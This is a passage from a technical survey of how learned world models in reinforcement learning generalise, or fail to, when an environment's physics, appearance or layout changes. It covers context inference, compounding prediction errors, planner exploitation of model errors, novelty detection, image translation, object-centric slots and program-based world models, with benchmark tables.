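The input consists of changes in state, $\Delta s$, because these worked better than the states themselves. The forward model $f$ uses $\hat c_t$ to predict the next state. A second model, $b$, runs backwards and predicts the current state from the next one. Training minimises the average over $M$ future steps of

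$$-\log f(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, \hat c_t) \;-\; \beta \log b(s_i \mid s_{i+1}, a_i, \hat c_t),$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the backward predictions. Their purpose is to stop the context vector from specialising in the forward motion it trained on. In an ablation on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the full loss gave the best results under extreme changes.

Lee and colleagues varied masses and other constants in training, then tested values moderately and extremely far outside the training range. The model-based agents planned with an ensemble of dynamics models and were given the true reward function. PPO appears here for comparison. The figures are average returns over five runs:

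| Body | Agent | Training range | Moderate change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Ensemble | 4,347 | 2,020 | 1,422 |
| | Ensemble with inferred context | 8,264 | 7,087 | 4,662 |
| | PPO | 2,043 | 808 | 574 |
| Ant (four-legged) | Ensemble | 1,183 | 1,075 | 857 |
| | Ensemble with inferred context | 2,848 | 2,121 | 1,201 |
| | PPO | 212 | 149 | 117 |
| SlimHumanoid | Ensemble | 1,340 | 759 | 810 |
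| | Ensemble with inferred context | 1,372 | 904 | 815 |
| | PPO | 7,686 | 3,761 | 2,752 |

On HalfCheetah, the ensemble kept 46% of its return under moderate changes, and inferring the context raised this to 86%. On Ant, inferring the context raised the returns but lowered the share kept from 91% to 74%. Much of the benefit on Ant therefore came from learning the task better during training. On SlimHumanoid, the differences are well within the variation between runs.

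Giving the model more history didn't help by itself. When Lee and colleagues fed recent transitions directly into a single dynamics model, its HalfCheetah return under moderate changes fell from 1,027 to 761. With a context encoder, the return rose to 1,556.

Neither PPO nor the plain model-based ensemble held up better overall. On HalfCheetah, PPO kept 40% of its return under moderate changes, slightly less than the ensemble did. On the pole-balancing task, PPO's return fell only from 200 to 199, while the ensemble's fell from 194 to 171. The inferred context also helped PPO on HalfCheetah, raising its return under moderate changes from 808 to 1,224.

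Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to DreamerV3 in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*. Their context encoder also learns by helping to predict the next observation, and its output goes into the agent's image or state encoder. In Ball-in-Cup, they trained with gravity between 4.9 and 14.7 and string lengths between 0.15 and 0.45. The tests widened these ranges to between 0.98 and 19.6 for gravity and between 0.03 and 0.6 for string length.

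Every agent scored between 0.92 and 0.95 inside the training range and between 0.14 and 0.37 outside it. From images, the best version with an inferred context improved on ordinary DreamerV3's score outside the range by 96%, but only from about 0.14 to 0.27. From numerical measurements, it scored 0.37, compared with about 0.20 for ordinary DreamerV3 and 0.23 and 0.28 for two agents that received the true constants.

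Röder and colleagues suggest that an inferred context works better than the real one because agents overfit to the true constants they receive in training. A more specific possibility is that different constants can produce the same motion. For small swings, a ball on a string of length $L$ under gravity $g$ swings at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{g/L}$, so gravity of 19.6 with a string of 0.4 gives the same rate as gravity of 9.8 with a string of 0.2. The values 9.8 and 0.2 both lie within the training range. An encoder that infers context from motion could therefore treat the new setting as a familiar one, while an agent that receives the number 19.6 could not.

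One experiment fits this explanation. Changing the most influential of the eight numbers in the inferred context made the imagined ball move as if the string were shorter and gravity stronger at the same time, so that number evidently mixes the two constants. But inferring the context isn't always better than being given the true constants. On the walking task with images, an agent given the true constants scored 0.78 outside the range, and the best agent with an inferred context scored 0.76.

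Röder and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a short stretch of motion can reveal nearly everything about the context. One assumption is that the agent moves in ways that make different contexts distinguishable. A robot that stands still gets no evidence that the floor is slippery. The theorem concerns only the information in the context vector, which an agent can still use badly.

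### Familiar parts in new combinations

A dynamics model can fail even when every quantity stays within its training range. A robot may have visited every part of a room and pushed in every direction, but never in a particular direction from a particular spot. AnyGoal, the benchmark for which Nam and colleagues built Avoid-T, tests new combinations of this kind. It derives eight new tasks from four existing ones: moving between two rooms, Push-T, inserting a peg with a robot arm, and moving a cube with a gripper. The models train only on demonstrations of the original tasks.

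The researchers first checked each quantity separately, such as the block's position or the agent's action. At least 99% of its values in the new task had to lie within the range in the demonstrations, and at least 95% had to fall where the demonstrations weren't extremely sparse. They skipped the range check for angles that wrap around. They then estimated how common the full combinations of quantities were in the demonstrations and chose tasks in which many combinations were rare.

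To separate encoder faults from dynamics faults, they also trained predictors on the true state, meaning positions, angles and similar quantities taken directly from the simulator. These predictors have no encoder, so an encoder can't cause their failures. If one succeeds where an image-based model fails, the fault probably lies in what the image-based model's encoder produces.

The table gives planning success rates in per cent. The sensorimotor model uses the same family of networks as LeWM, but it also learns by inferring the agent's action from consecutive images. The true-state predictor uses the same type of dynamics model as LeWM.

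| Task | LeWM | Sensorimotor model | DINO-WM | True-state predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (original) | 85 | 85 | 74 | 93 |
| Avoid the block | 27 | 85 | 11 | 100 |
| Push the block into a cross shape | 46 | 32 | 41 | 71 |
| Push the block away from the goal | 57 | 51 | 42 | 81 |
| Insert a peg (original) | 27 | 70 | 35 | 74 |
| Move around the box without touching the peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 92 |
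| Extract the peg | 6 | 24 | 11 | 17 |

When the agent only has to avoid the block, the true-state predictor succeeds every time. Its dynamics model can combine familiar positions and movements, so LeWM's drop to 27% suggests a problem with LeWM's encoder. The sensorimotor model stays at 85%, which suggests that training the encoder to register the effects of actions helped.

In tasks with contact, however, the true-state predictor does worse too, falling from 93% to 71% in one task and from 74% to 17% in another. The new tasks may be harder to plan, but the predictions also got worse. Over five environment steps, the true-state predictor's error was 476 times its Push-T level when the block had to form a cross, but only 1.2 times that level when the agent had to avoid the block.

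That factor of 476 is large partly because the original error was only 0.000005. LeWM's error grew only eightfold on the same task, but it planned worse. The same caution applies to the log ratio in the four-room study.

Predicting the true state doesn't always lead to the best plans. On the original cube task, planning with the true-state predictor succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 73% for the sensorimotor model. The planner ranks plans by the squared distance between the predicted state and the goal, which may be a poor measure of progress when the state is a list of raw positions and angles.

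Contact is hard to recombine because the effects of state and action no longer add up separately. Suppose that they did, so that $T(z, a) = f(z) + g(a)$. A model that knew three combinations of two states and two actions could then work out the fourth:

$$T(z_2, a_2) = T(z_1, a_2) + T(z_2, a_1) - T(z_1, a_1).$$

Adding up separate effects can predict how a disc moves over an empty canvas. It can't predict what happens when the canvas also has a block, because moving the disc to the right pushes the block if the disc is on the block's left but not if the disc is well above it.

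Recombination can still work if each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs and the training data cover those inputs in combination. The obstacle rule, for example, depends only on the cell ahead, and one furnished room supplies examples of both free and blocked cells even though it shows only one arrangement of furniture. Nam and colleagues prove a general version of this, but they assume that the model has already found the right local rules, which expert demonstrations don't guarantee.

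They also checked whether the models used the action at all. They held the state fixed, replaced the expert's action with others, and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed less in situations where experts nearly always do the same thing, such as approaching the block in Push-T. This is what one would expect if the models had taken a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that they did, because a small response can be correct.

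### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Planetary motion is a good test of whether a model that predicts accurately enough also learns the general rule by itself, because the rule is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

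The researchers then trained the model further to output the force of gravity, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The true force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time for a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

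Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in a corridor of five cells. They trained networks on lists of moves to predict a legal next move, and the transformer's predictions were legal 100% of the time. They then gave each cell a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks on a few examples. A network that represented each list by its final cell would give the same label to any two lists that end in the same place. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the transformer scored 0.48 and the LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78. The networks tended to group cells that allow the same next moves, as the three middle cells do.

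Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the planetary failure to the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions in training so that the model learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions it received, and used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity inside it. A fit of 1 is perfect:

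| Past positions | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law, at least approximately:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\, GM\, \frac{\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t \rVert^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the last adds the sun's pull, with $GM$ setting its strength. Given 100 past positions, the model can instead fit an ellipse to them and extend it, as Kepler did.

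The model with the longer history made more accurate long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting models by accuracy on familiar orbits would favour the one that represents the force less precisely. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would predict better in situations unlike its training, but their experiments don't test this. A probe can show that a quantity is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to predict.

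Cutting the history to two positions works here because $GM$ is the same for every orbit, so there is no context to infer. A robot that has to infer its own mass needs at least three positions, because two give its speed and a third shows how much a push changed that speed.

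## Acting on a model that no longer fits

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how the agent uses it. A one-centimetre error rarely matters for a single step, but an agent that plans or practises in imagined rollouts relies on predictions many steps ahead.

### How errors grow over a rollout

In a rollout, the model's prediction for one step becomes its input for the next. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on controlling small drones, attributes the growth of errors to this reuse of predictions, since every step after the first starts from a state that all the earlier errors have shifted away from the real one.

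Let $e_k$ be the distance between the predicted and the real state after $k$ steps. Suppose that the model errs by at most $\epsilon$ when it predicts one step from a real state. Suppose also that when it moves two different states forward by one step, the gap between them grows by a factor of at most $L$. Then $e_{k+1} \le L e_k + \epsilon$, and after $H$ steps (for $L \neq 1$)

$$e_H \le L^H e_0 + \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

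The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar bound for a rollout that starts from the correct state, and credits it to Asadi and colleagues (2018).

If $\epsilon$ is 1 centimetre and the starting state is correct, the error after ten steps is at most 4.5 centimetres when $L$ is 0.8, 10 when it is 1, and 26 when it is 1.2. Small differences shrink when a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl, as in the first case, and grow when a pole is balanced on its end, as in the last. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, studied simulated and real systems and found that the system's own dynamics affected the size and shape of the error more than anything else.

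The three kinds of change affect this formula differently. New paint can make the encoder produce the wrong starting state, which raises $e_0$. A polished floor raises $\epsilon$ at nearly every step. A moved wardrobe may raise $\epsilon$ in only one cell, but by a lot. If the model follows the coordinate rule and predicts that the robot will pass through the wardrobe, the rest of the rollout takes place on the wrong side of it.

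An agent that replans after every action starts each rollout from a fresh observation, so errors from the previous rollout don't carry over. Replanning doesn't help with errors caused by repainting the environment, because the new paint will still be in the next image.

### Plans that look better than they are

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error. The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 on average, so the chosen plan looks about 2.5 better than it is.

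This effect is called the optimizer's curse. With 30 options the overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. The overestimate therefore grows slowly with the number of plans but in direct proportion to the size of the errors. If a change in the environment makes the errors ten times as large, the best of 100 plans looks better than it is by about 25 of the original standard deviations.

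When all the plans are equally good, the agent loses nothing whichever one it chooses. The danger is when the model is less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose 50 familiar plans are each worth 1 and the model's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while 50 unfamiliar plans are each worth 0 and have errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best familiar plan will look worth about 1.2 and the best unfamiliar one about 2.25, so the planner will usually pick a worthless plan. Real plans often share part of their error, which reduces the effect.

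Many planners search further around the plans that the model scores well, which can lead them deeper into the model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) describes an earlier case from Boney and colleagues in which the true return fell as planning continued, while the predicted return stayed high. It also tests how often two common planners, CEM and MPPI, end in such misleading plans on publicly released world models. In one comparison, the rates ranged from 7% to 52%. Clipping the actions to a limited range lowered these two figures to 1% and 37%, so extreme actions explain only part of the problem.

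Other planners adjust the actions by following the gradient of the predicted outcome, which efficiently finds both good plans and errors in the model. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) blocks the gradient through the model's state inputs so that the search can't exploit small, unrealistic shifts in the state. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) corrects the planner's trajectories and trains the model further on them, which extends the training data to the states that planning reaches.

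A policy can also exploit a model's errors while it trains on imagined rollouts, but the agent is still acting in the real environment, so its failures enter the replay buffer and correct the model. Once its weights are frozen, the policy no longer searches for new behaviour, whereas a planner keeps searching after deployment, using a model whose errors may have grown when the environment changed.

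### Planning now or practising beforehand

That is a reason to expect planners to do worse after a change, but they might also do better, because a planner can work out a response to a situation the agent has never met. A policy trained on imagined rollouts has practised only in situations its model could imagine. In DreamerV3, those rollouts start from remembered situations, so the policy practises in the environment as it was before the change.

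When the paint changes, neither planning nor acting without lookahead has an obvious advantage, because both rely on the same faulty latent state. In Srivastava and colleagues' altered houses, DreamerV3, which acts without lookahead, kept somewhat more of its success than TD-MPC2, which plans at every step. The two agents differ in many other ways, so planning may not explain the gap.

Planning helps most when the layout changes. With an accurate latent state and model, a planner can find a detour round the moved wardrobe, but only if the detour fits within its horizon. Beyond that horizon, TD-MPC2 relies on its learned value estimate. If that estimate is still higher for the cell in front of the wardrobe than for nearby cells, and the detour takes twelve steps, a planner with a five-step horizon may keep the robot where it is.

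MuZero plans before every move but still failed in new Procgen mazes, perhaps because its model was inaccurate for the unfamiliar routes they required.

A planner and a policy can both partly correct for a change in physics by reacting to where the robot ends up. Suppose a polished floor makes each roll 20% longer than predicted. Over 2.5 metres, a robot that never checks its position overshoots by 50 centimetres. If it checks after every roll and plans no roll longer than 25 centimetres, it overshoots by at most 5 centimetres. A policy that receives a new observation at every step gets this benefit, but a planner that carries out many actions before replanning, as in Maes and colleagues' tests on Push-T, loses most of it.

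If the latent state encodes how slippery the floor is, a planner can immediately use the corrected predictions to brake earlier. A policy must also have learned how to act on such a floor. An agent with a context vector could train its policy for this by feeding unfamiliar friction values to its model, but the training would be only as good as the model's predictions for those values.

### When a model generalises better than a value function

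A value function can also generalise to new situations, so it isn't obvious that learning a model first helps. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) proves that it can in deterministic environments with a known reward function.

They compare two ways to use a dataset $D$. The first discards every model that contradicts the data, then works out the optimal action values for each remaining model. Call this set of value functions $H_M(D)$. The second skips the models and keeps every candidate value function that satisfies the Bellman equation for each observed transition,

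$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

We call this set $H_B(D)$. By the theorem, $H_M(D) \subseteq H_B(D)$, and the inclusion is strict for some environments and datasets. Learning a model therefore never leaves more possibilities open, and sometimes leaves fewer.

Suppose the robot's left and right controls may be swapped, and it first tries them in a locked room with no rewards. With a model, one left turn is enough to learn whether they are swapped, and the answer applies in every room. But every action in the locked room is worth 0 whether or not the controls are swapped. Both value functions satisfy the equation there, so the second method learns nothing about which way to turn in the hallway.

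The advantage disappears if the class of models allows every action in every state to have any result. The agent would then learn nothing about turns elsewhere from one turn in the locked room. The theorem also assumes that the true model is among the candidates and that both methods start with the same knowledge, which neural networks don't guarantee.

Young and colleagues then tested the idea with neural networks in 3-by-3 mazes. All three agents had complete data from mazes with one wall, and varying amounts from the two-wall mazes used in the test. They learned action values with DQN, one from stored transitions and the other two from 1-step or 10-step rollouts of a learned model. An agent failed if, in any cell, most of its 30 runs chose the wrong action.

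| Data from the two-wall mazes | Stored transitions | Model, 1 step | Model, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every transition | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only moves along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only moves from the farthest cell | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The second row shows a cell where the model helps. The data for that cell contain only the correct move, to the right. In every one-wall maze, moving up from that cell is better, and the agent without a model wrongly applies this to the new maze. The model can predict that moving up now leads into a wall, because it has learned what walls do.

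The last row shows the limit of imagined practice. Rollouts started only from stored states, so agents without data from the two-wall mazes never practised there. Young and colleagues point out that planning at test time would help here, though they didn't test it. They found that the model predicted the agent's position almost perfectly throughout the two-wall mazes. If this was also true of the model trained without data from those mazes, the agent had a good model of the new layout but, without planning at test time, no way to use it.

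In larger experiments, the agents collected their own data. In ProcMaze, every episode has a new maze. In ButtonGrid, the agent has to switch on a set of randomly placed buttons. Both have what Young and colleagues call factored structure, meaning that local rules, like the obstacle rule, hold whatever the rest of the grid looks like. In the more complex versions, agents using a simple learned model clearly outperformed agents using stored transitions, and the gap was larger with 100,000 steps of experience than with a million. A Dreamer-like model with categorical latent states also did well with a million steps but much worse with 100,000.

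OpenGrid is an empty grid where each cell is just a separate label, so the model had no structure to learn and had to memorise every transition. It performed worse than stored transitions, and the gap widened as the grid grew.

A learned model's errors can sometimes help the agent. In PanFlute, the agent earns a reward only when it activates the ends of all the pipes, of which there are up to nine, at the same moment. In the harder versions, some learned models led to better results than a perfect model because they wrongly predicted some reward when most of the pipes were active, which guided the agent towards activating them all. Models from the middle of training were more useful than fully trained ones.

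These results support learning a model when its network can pick up local rules and the data contain enough examples of them. But they are about learning efficiency. ProcMaze draws its training and test mazes from the same generator, and its inputs list the walls directly, so the agent doesn't have to recognise a wall in a new colour.

### Detecting a change by surprise

A world model can also help after deployment, because the agent can compare the model's predictions with what happens. A large mismatch suggests that something has changed.

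Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built a detector for DreamerV2 that needs no hand-set threshold. It measures surprise as the divergence between the latent state inferred with the new image and the one predicted from memory alone. It raises an alarm when

$$\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)] > \mathrm{KL}[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0)] - \mathrm{KL}[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)],$$

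where $h_0$ is an empty memory. The right-hand side measures how much closer the image alone comes to the inferred state than a prediction with neither image nor memory. In a familiar environment, memory predicts the state well and the left-hand side stays small. After a change, the left-hand side tends to rise and the right-hand side to fall.

The detector gave false alarms at most 1% of the time in every unchanged environment tested. RIQN, an earlier detector, averaged 28% on control tasks and 31% on Atari games. The time the new detector took to find a real change varied widely. In the table, a separation of 1 means the surprise score perfectly distinguishes changed from normal situations, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

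| Environment | What changed | Average delay (steps) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Colour of the cars | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more |
| Seaquest | Gravity | 46 | 0.95 |
| Walker | Friction (two settings) | 17 and 6 | 0.96 and 0.99 |
| Quadruped | Damping (two settings) | 90 and 113 | 0.51 and 0.51 |

New colours are visible in the first image, but a change in physics can be detected only from how things move. On the quadruped, the detector's score carried almost no information about the change in damping. The study used Atari variants from HackAtari, but it measured detection, not how well DreamerV2 played them.

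An agent can also be surprised by a part of the old environment that it never explored, so surprise alone doesn't show that the environment has changed. In a small grid world, an agent that had always walked through a door from left to right set off the detector when it first faced the door from the other side. Training the agent from both sides raised the detector's accuracy in that test from 0.49 to 0.91.

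An alarm lets an operator stop the robot, but it doesn't improve the robot's behaviour. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) uses the signal to decide which inputs to ignore. If a car has several sensors, the method looks for the combination that causes the least surprise. This works only if sensors were randomly dropped during training and at least one sensor still works. With a single camera, the agent rejects an image if the model's error in reconstructing it is more than five standard deviations above the usual level. The agent then continues from its predicted latent state until it accepts an image again.

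In a driving simulator, this method kept DreamerV3's scores higher than those of the other methods when glare, noise or colour fringes corrupted the images. In one test, described in the supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026), the car met an unfamiliar road event that called for a cautious response, such as pulling over. Every attempt failed without such a response. Instructing the car to respond cautiously reduced failures to 63%, and also protecting the latent state from the strange images reduced them to 8%.

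Ignoring images works when glare lasts only a few seconds. But a repainted hallway looks strange in every image, so the robot would have to drive on predictions alone, and these drift further from reality at every step.

### Translating the new images into old ones

For a lasting change of appearance, another option is to put a translator in front of the agent. Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to turn unfamiliar images into familiar ones while the policy and the world model stay frozen. Their method, SCMA, has no matching pairs of old and new images to learn from. It uses three training signals instead:

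- The world model, given the agent's actions, should be able to reconstruct the translated images.
- A second network must be able to recover the original image from the translation, which discourages clean pictures that have nothing to do with the scene.
- The world model should predict the correct rewards from the translations.

If the robot passes through two similar hallways equally often, a translator that swaps them could satisfy the first two signals. The third signal reveals the swap if only one hallway leads to a reward, because the translator then produces wrong reward predictions.

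Zhou and colleagues trained a Dreamer agent for a million steps on ordinary control tasks, then let SCMA practise in the changed environment for another 100,000 steps, or 400,000 for video backgrounds. PAD, an older method, instead adjusts the agent's encoder through side tasks such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. These are average scores over five tasks after adaptation:

| Change | SCMA | SCMA without rewards | PAD |
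|---|---|---|---|
| Video background | 841 | 317 | 159 |
| Moving camera | 861 | 451 | 703 |
| Random colours | 906 | 646 | 652 |
| A quarter of the image covered | 895 | 312 | 140 |

Without rewards, which a robot in someone's home may not receive, SCMA loses much of its benefit and does worse than PAD when the camera moves.

The paper also lists zero-shot scores for agents that trained on artificially altered images and had no practice in the changed environments. Any comparison with them should account for SCMA's extra steps. With random colours, one of these agents, SVEA, averaged 895, almost the same as SCMA. With covered images, the best of them, SGQN, averaged 276, and SCMA's extra practice clearly helped. Adding SCMA's finished translator to SGQN raised that score to 519 without changing the policy, which suggests that several robots in the same building could share a translator.

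SCMA did badly on a task where a robot arm lifts an object, scoring 19 under mild visual changes and 15 under extreme ones. It also relies on the old dynamics. If someone moves a wardrobe, the frozen world model still predicts it in its old place, so the translator might learn to draw it there.

### Removing objects before planning

*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining the world model. In its experiments, a robot arm has to put a green pepper in a pan while unfamiliar objects, such as a kettle or a cardboard box, stand on the table. The arm's world model, DINO-WM, was trained on 500 recordings without these objects. In the model's predictions, the new objects warp or vanish within a few frames, and sometimes the pepper vanishes too.

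The method, ReOI, uses this fault to find the objects. The world model first predicts the result of a safe, familiar action. GPT-4o, a model that handles images and text, compares the first and fifth frames and lists whatever has disappeared or become distorted. Other networks erase those objects from the camera image, and the world model predicts the result of each candidate plan in the cleaned scene. ReOI then pastes the objects back into the predicted frames at the correct depth, and GPT-4o rejects any plan in which the arm would hit one.

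Pasting them back is essential because a kettle that has nothing to do with the pepper can still be in the arm's way. If the encoder ignored the kettle, the arm would hit it.

| Method | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM alone | 20% | 40% |
| Rejecting plans where the model is unreliable | 0% | 10% |
| ReOI | 70% | 10% |

Each row comes from only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. With caution alone (the middle row), the robot rarely hits anything but never finishes the task.

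ReOI works only for objects that stay still, and it can't plan to push one aside because the cleaned scene doesn't contain that object. Chen and colleagues also partly adapted the system to the test environment by training the decoder that draws the predicted frames on 80 further recordings made there, which included unfamiliar objects. They left the dynamics model unchanged.

### Continuing to learn

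When the floor becomes slippery, the dynamics model has to learn from new data or already be able to infer friction from motion, because an agent can't learn about the change by translating or erasing.

An agent that never stops training can adapt using the same training loop as before, as Policy-Shaped Prediction did when it recovered from a new rule for choosing backgrounds. But old data can slow it down. If the replay buffer holds a million steps from the old floor and the agent samples evenly, the first 10,000 steps on the new floor make up about 1% of each training batch. Until the model learns the new floor, the robot acts on predictions based mostly on the old one.

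Choosing the new data well can reduce the amount needed. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) attributes false predictions to gaps in the training data. Its method rewards the agent for visiting places where the model is likely to be wrong, and as few as 50 real trajectories were enough to adapt a pretrained world model to an unseen environment. On a physical robot, though, this means deliberately acting where the model's predictions are least reliable.

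## Building in objects and rules, or borrowing pretrained vision

An agent trained in one house has no evidence that a wardrobe blocks the way wherever it stands, or that a blue wall is still a wall after someone paints it white. Its designers can supply some of this knowledge before training starts. They can build a world model that represents a scene as separate objects or expresses its predictions as explicit rules, or they can use an encoder that other researchers have trained on large collections of pictures.

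### One rule for every object

An object-centric world model replaces the single latent state with a small set of vectors called slots, ideally one for each object and one for the background. In slot attention, the usual method, the slots compete for patches of the image. If $u_p$ is a vector that describes patch $p$ and $q_k$ is a vector that expresses what slot $k$ is looking for, the share of the patch that goes to the slot is

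$$A_{pk} = \frac{e^{q_k \cdot u_p}}{\sum_j e^{q_j \cdot u_p}}.$$

The shares of each patch add up to 1, so when one slot takes a larger share of the wardrobe's patches, less of them is left for the others. Each slot then takes in an average of the patches, weighted by its shares, and the competition repeats for a few rounds.

The dynamics model applies the same network $f$ to every slot:

$$z_k' = f\big(z_k, \{z_j\}_{j \neq k}, a\big).$$

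If $f$ learns that furniture blocks the way by colliding with one wardrobe, it applies the same rule to a second wardrobe. A model with a single latent vector can learn a different rule for each. Sharing $f$ across objects also provides more training data, because in a room with five pieces of furniture, collisions with any of them train the same network.

But even a shared $f$ could learn the coordinate rule that anything in cell (4, 7) blocks the way, because a slot usually records its object's position. Slots should therefore help more when the number of objects changes than when their positions change, unless $f$ uses the distances between objects or has trained on many arrangements.

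In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether slots help a planner when details change. They used Push-T and OGBench-Cube, in which a simulated robot arm moves a cube to a target. Their model, SlotContrast-WM, forms slots from the output of DINOv3, a frozen encoder, and predicts how they will change. They compared it with DINO-WM, which predicts a grid of patches from the frozen DINOv2 encoder, and with LeWM, which learns its own encoder and represents the whole image as one vector. All three models used the same planner and number of candidate plans.

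They first checked whether cleaner slots lead to better plans by saving the slot encoder at several points in its training and training a world model on each version. On Push-T, planning success rose with how well the slots separated the objects, with a correlation of 0.96. Later versions of an encoder may be better in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the separation was responsible. An older encoder, VideoSAUR, mixes objects with the background, yet a model built on it succeeded 74.7% of the time, compared with 84.7% for SlotContrast-WM. The VideoSAUR model reached 85.3% when it was given readings of the agent's own position and an extra training task, predicting hidden slots, so clean slots were evidently not essential in the familiar environment.

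Nazirjonov and colleagues then changed one detail at a time without further training. When the objects in Push-T changed colour, SlotContrast-WM kept the most success, DINO-WM lost a moderate amount, and LeWM's success collapsed. A new background colour reduced success for all three, LeWM most of all. All three failed when the disc or the block had a new shape, which Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute to a change in how the objects push against each other.

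On OGBench-Cube, success depends only on the cube ending up within 4 centimetres of its target, wherever the arm is. Random actions achieve this 48% of the time, compared with a 2% success rate on Push-T. SlotContrast-WM's 72.7% on the unchanged cube task is therefore only about halfway between random and perfect. When the background changed colour or the camera turned by 5 degrees, LeWM's score fell close to 48%, so its planning gave it almost no advantage over random actions. SlotContrast-WM and DINO-WM stayed close to their usual scores through every change.

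DINO-WM, which has no slots, held up nearly as well as the model with slots. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features are probably the main source of robustness, with slots adding a little. LeWM also differs from the other two in using one vector for the whole image, which may partly explain its collapse.

The study hardly tests the main argument for slots, because it never changes how many objects matter to the task. It changes colours, sizes, shapes, lighting and the camera, and in one case adds an irrelevant object. On Push-T, SlotContrast-WM has only four slots, which the disc, the block, the target outline and the background already fill, so an extra object would have to share a slot. Finding the objects is also not enough by itself, since the HackAtari agents that were given a list of objects still failed after many changes to the gameplay.

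### World models written as programs

The obstacle rule is easy to write as code: if the cell ahead is free, move forward, and otherwise stay. The code contains no coordinates or colours, so it works in every room. The coordinate rule is just as easy to write, but a language model's prior knowledge of walls and furniture acts as the inductive bias, making the model much less likely to propose that rule.

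*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) presents Pinductor, a system based on this idea. A language model receives a description of the task, ten recorded episodes and a template for the state, but no explanation of what the actions do. In the grid worlds, the template lists the contents of each cell, the agent's position and direction, and the object it is carrying. The language model writes code for how episodes begin, how states change, what the agent observes and what reward it receives.

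Pinductor tests the code against the recordings. The agent sees only part of the grid, so Pinductor runs the code on many guesses about the rest. If a guess leads to the observation $\hat o$ and the recording contains $o$, the guess receives a weight proportional to

$$e^{-d(\hat o,\, o)/\kappa},$$

where $d$ measures how much the two observations differ and $\kappa$ sets the tolerance. With $\kappa = 1$, a guess that gets only the agent's direction wrong, a difference of 1, keeps 37% of the weight of a perfect guess. The language model receives the overall score and the worst mispredictions, and revises its code. After several rounds, a planner uses one of the best programs.

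Given the same ten demonstrations, Pinductor did about as well on five grid tasks after three episodes of its own as DreamerV3 did after a thousand. It did better on a task with lava to avoid and worse on two others. Prior knowledge alone was not enough, since a program from a single request won 8% of episodes on the lava task, compared with 83% for the full procedure.

The right rule can still be missing from the data. In one game, the agent stacks blocks with a gripper and sees only the stack in front of it. Pinductor won 60% of episodes, while a similar method that could look up the hidden states after each episode won every one. Six and colleagues trace part of the difference to what happens when the gripper tries to move past the end of the row. Programs that handle this move differently fit the demonstrations equally well, and the agent's own play did not reliably correct the wrong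 ones. The language model's output also varies by chance. When the researchers sent the same request 50 times, it wrote an exactly correct program for this game 36% of the time.

The need for a state template is a major limitation. A robot with a camera would need another system to turn its images into labelled cells, and that system could fail in a repainted hallway just as an encoder does. Continuous physics is also difficult. Pinductor did poorly in early trials on pole balancing, although some programs contained sensible equations of motion. The hard part seemed to be fitting the constants, which a robot would also need to do on a polished floor.

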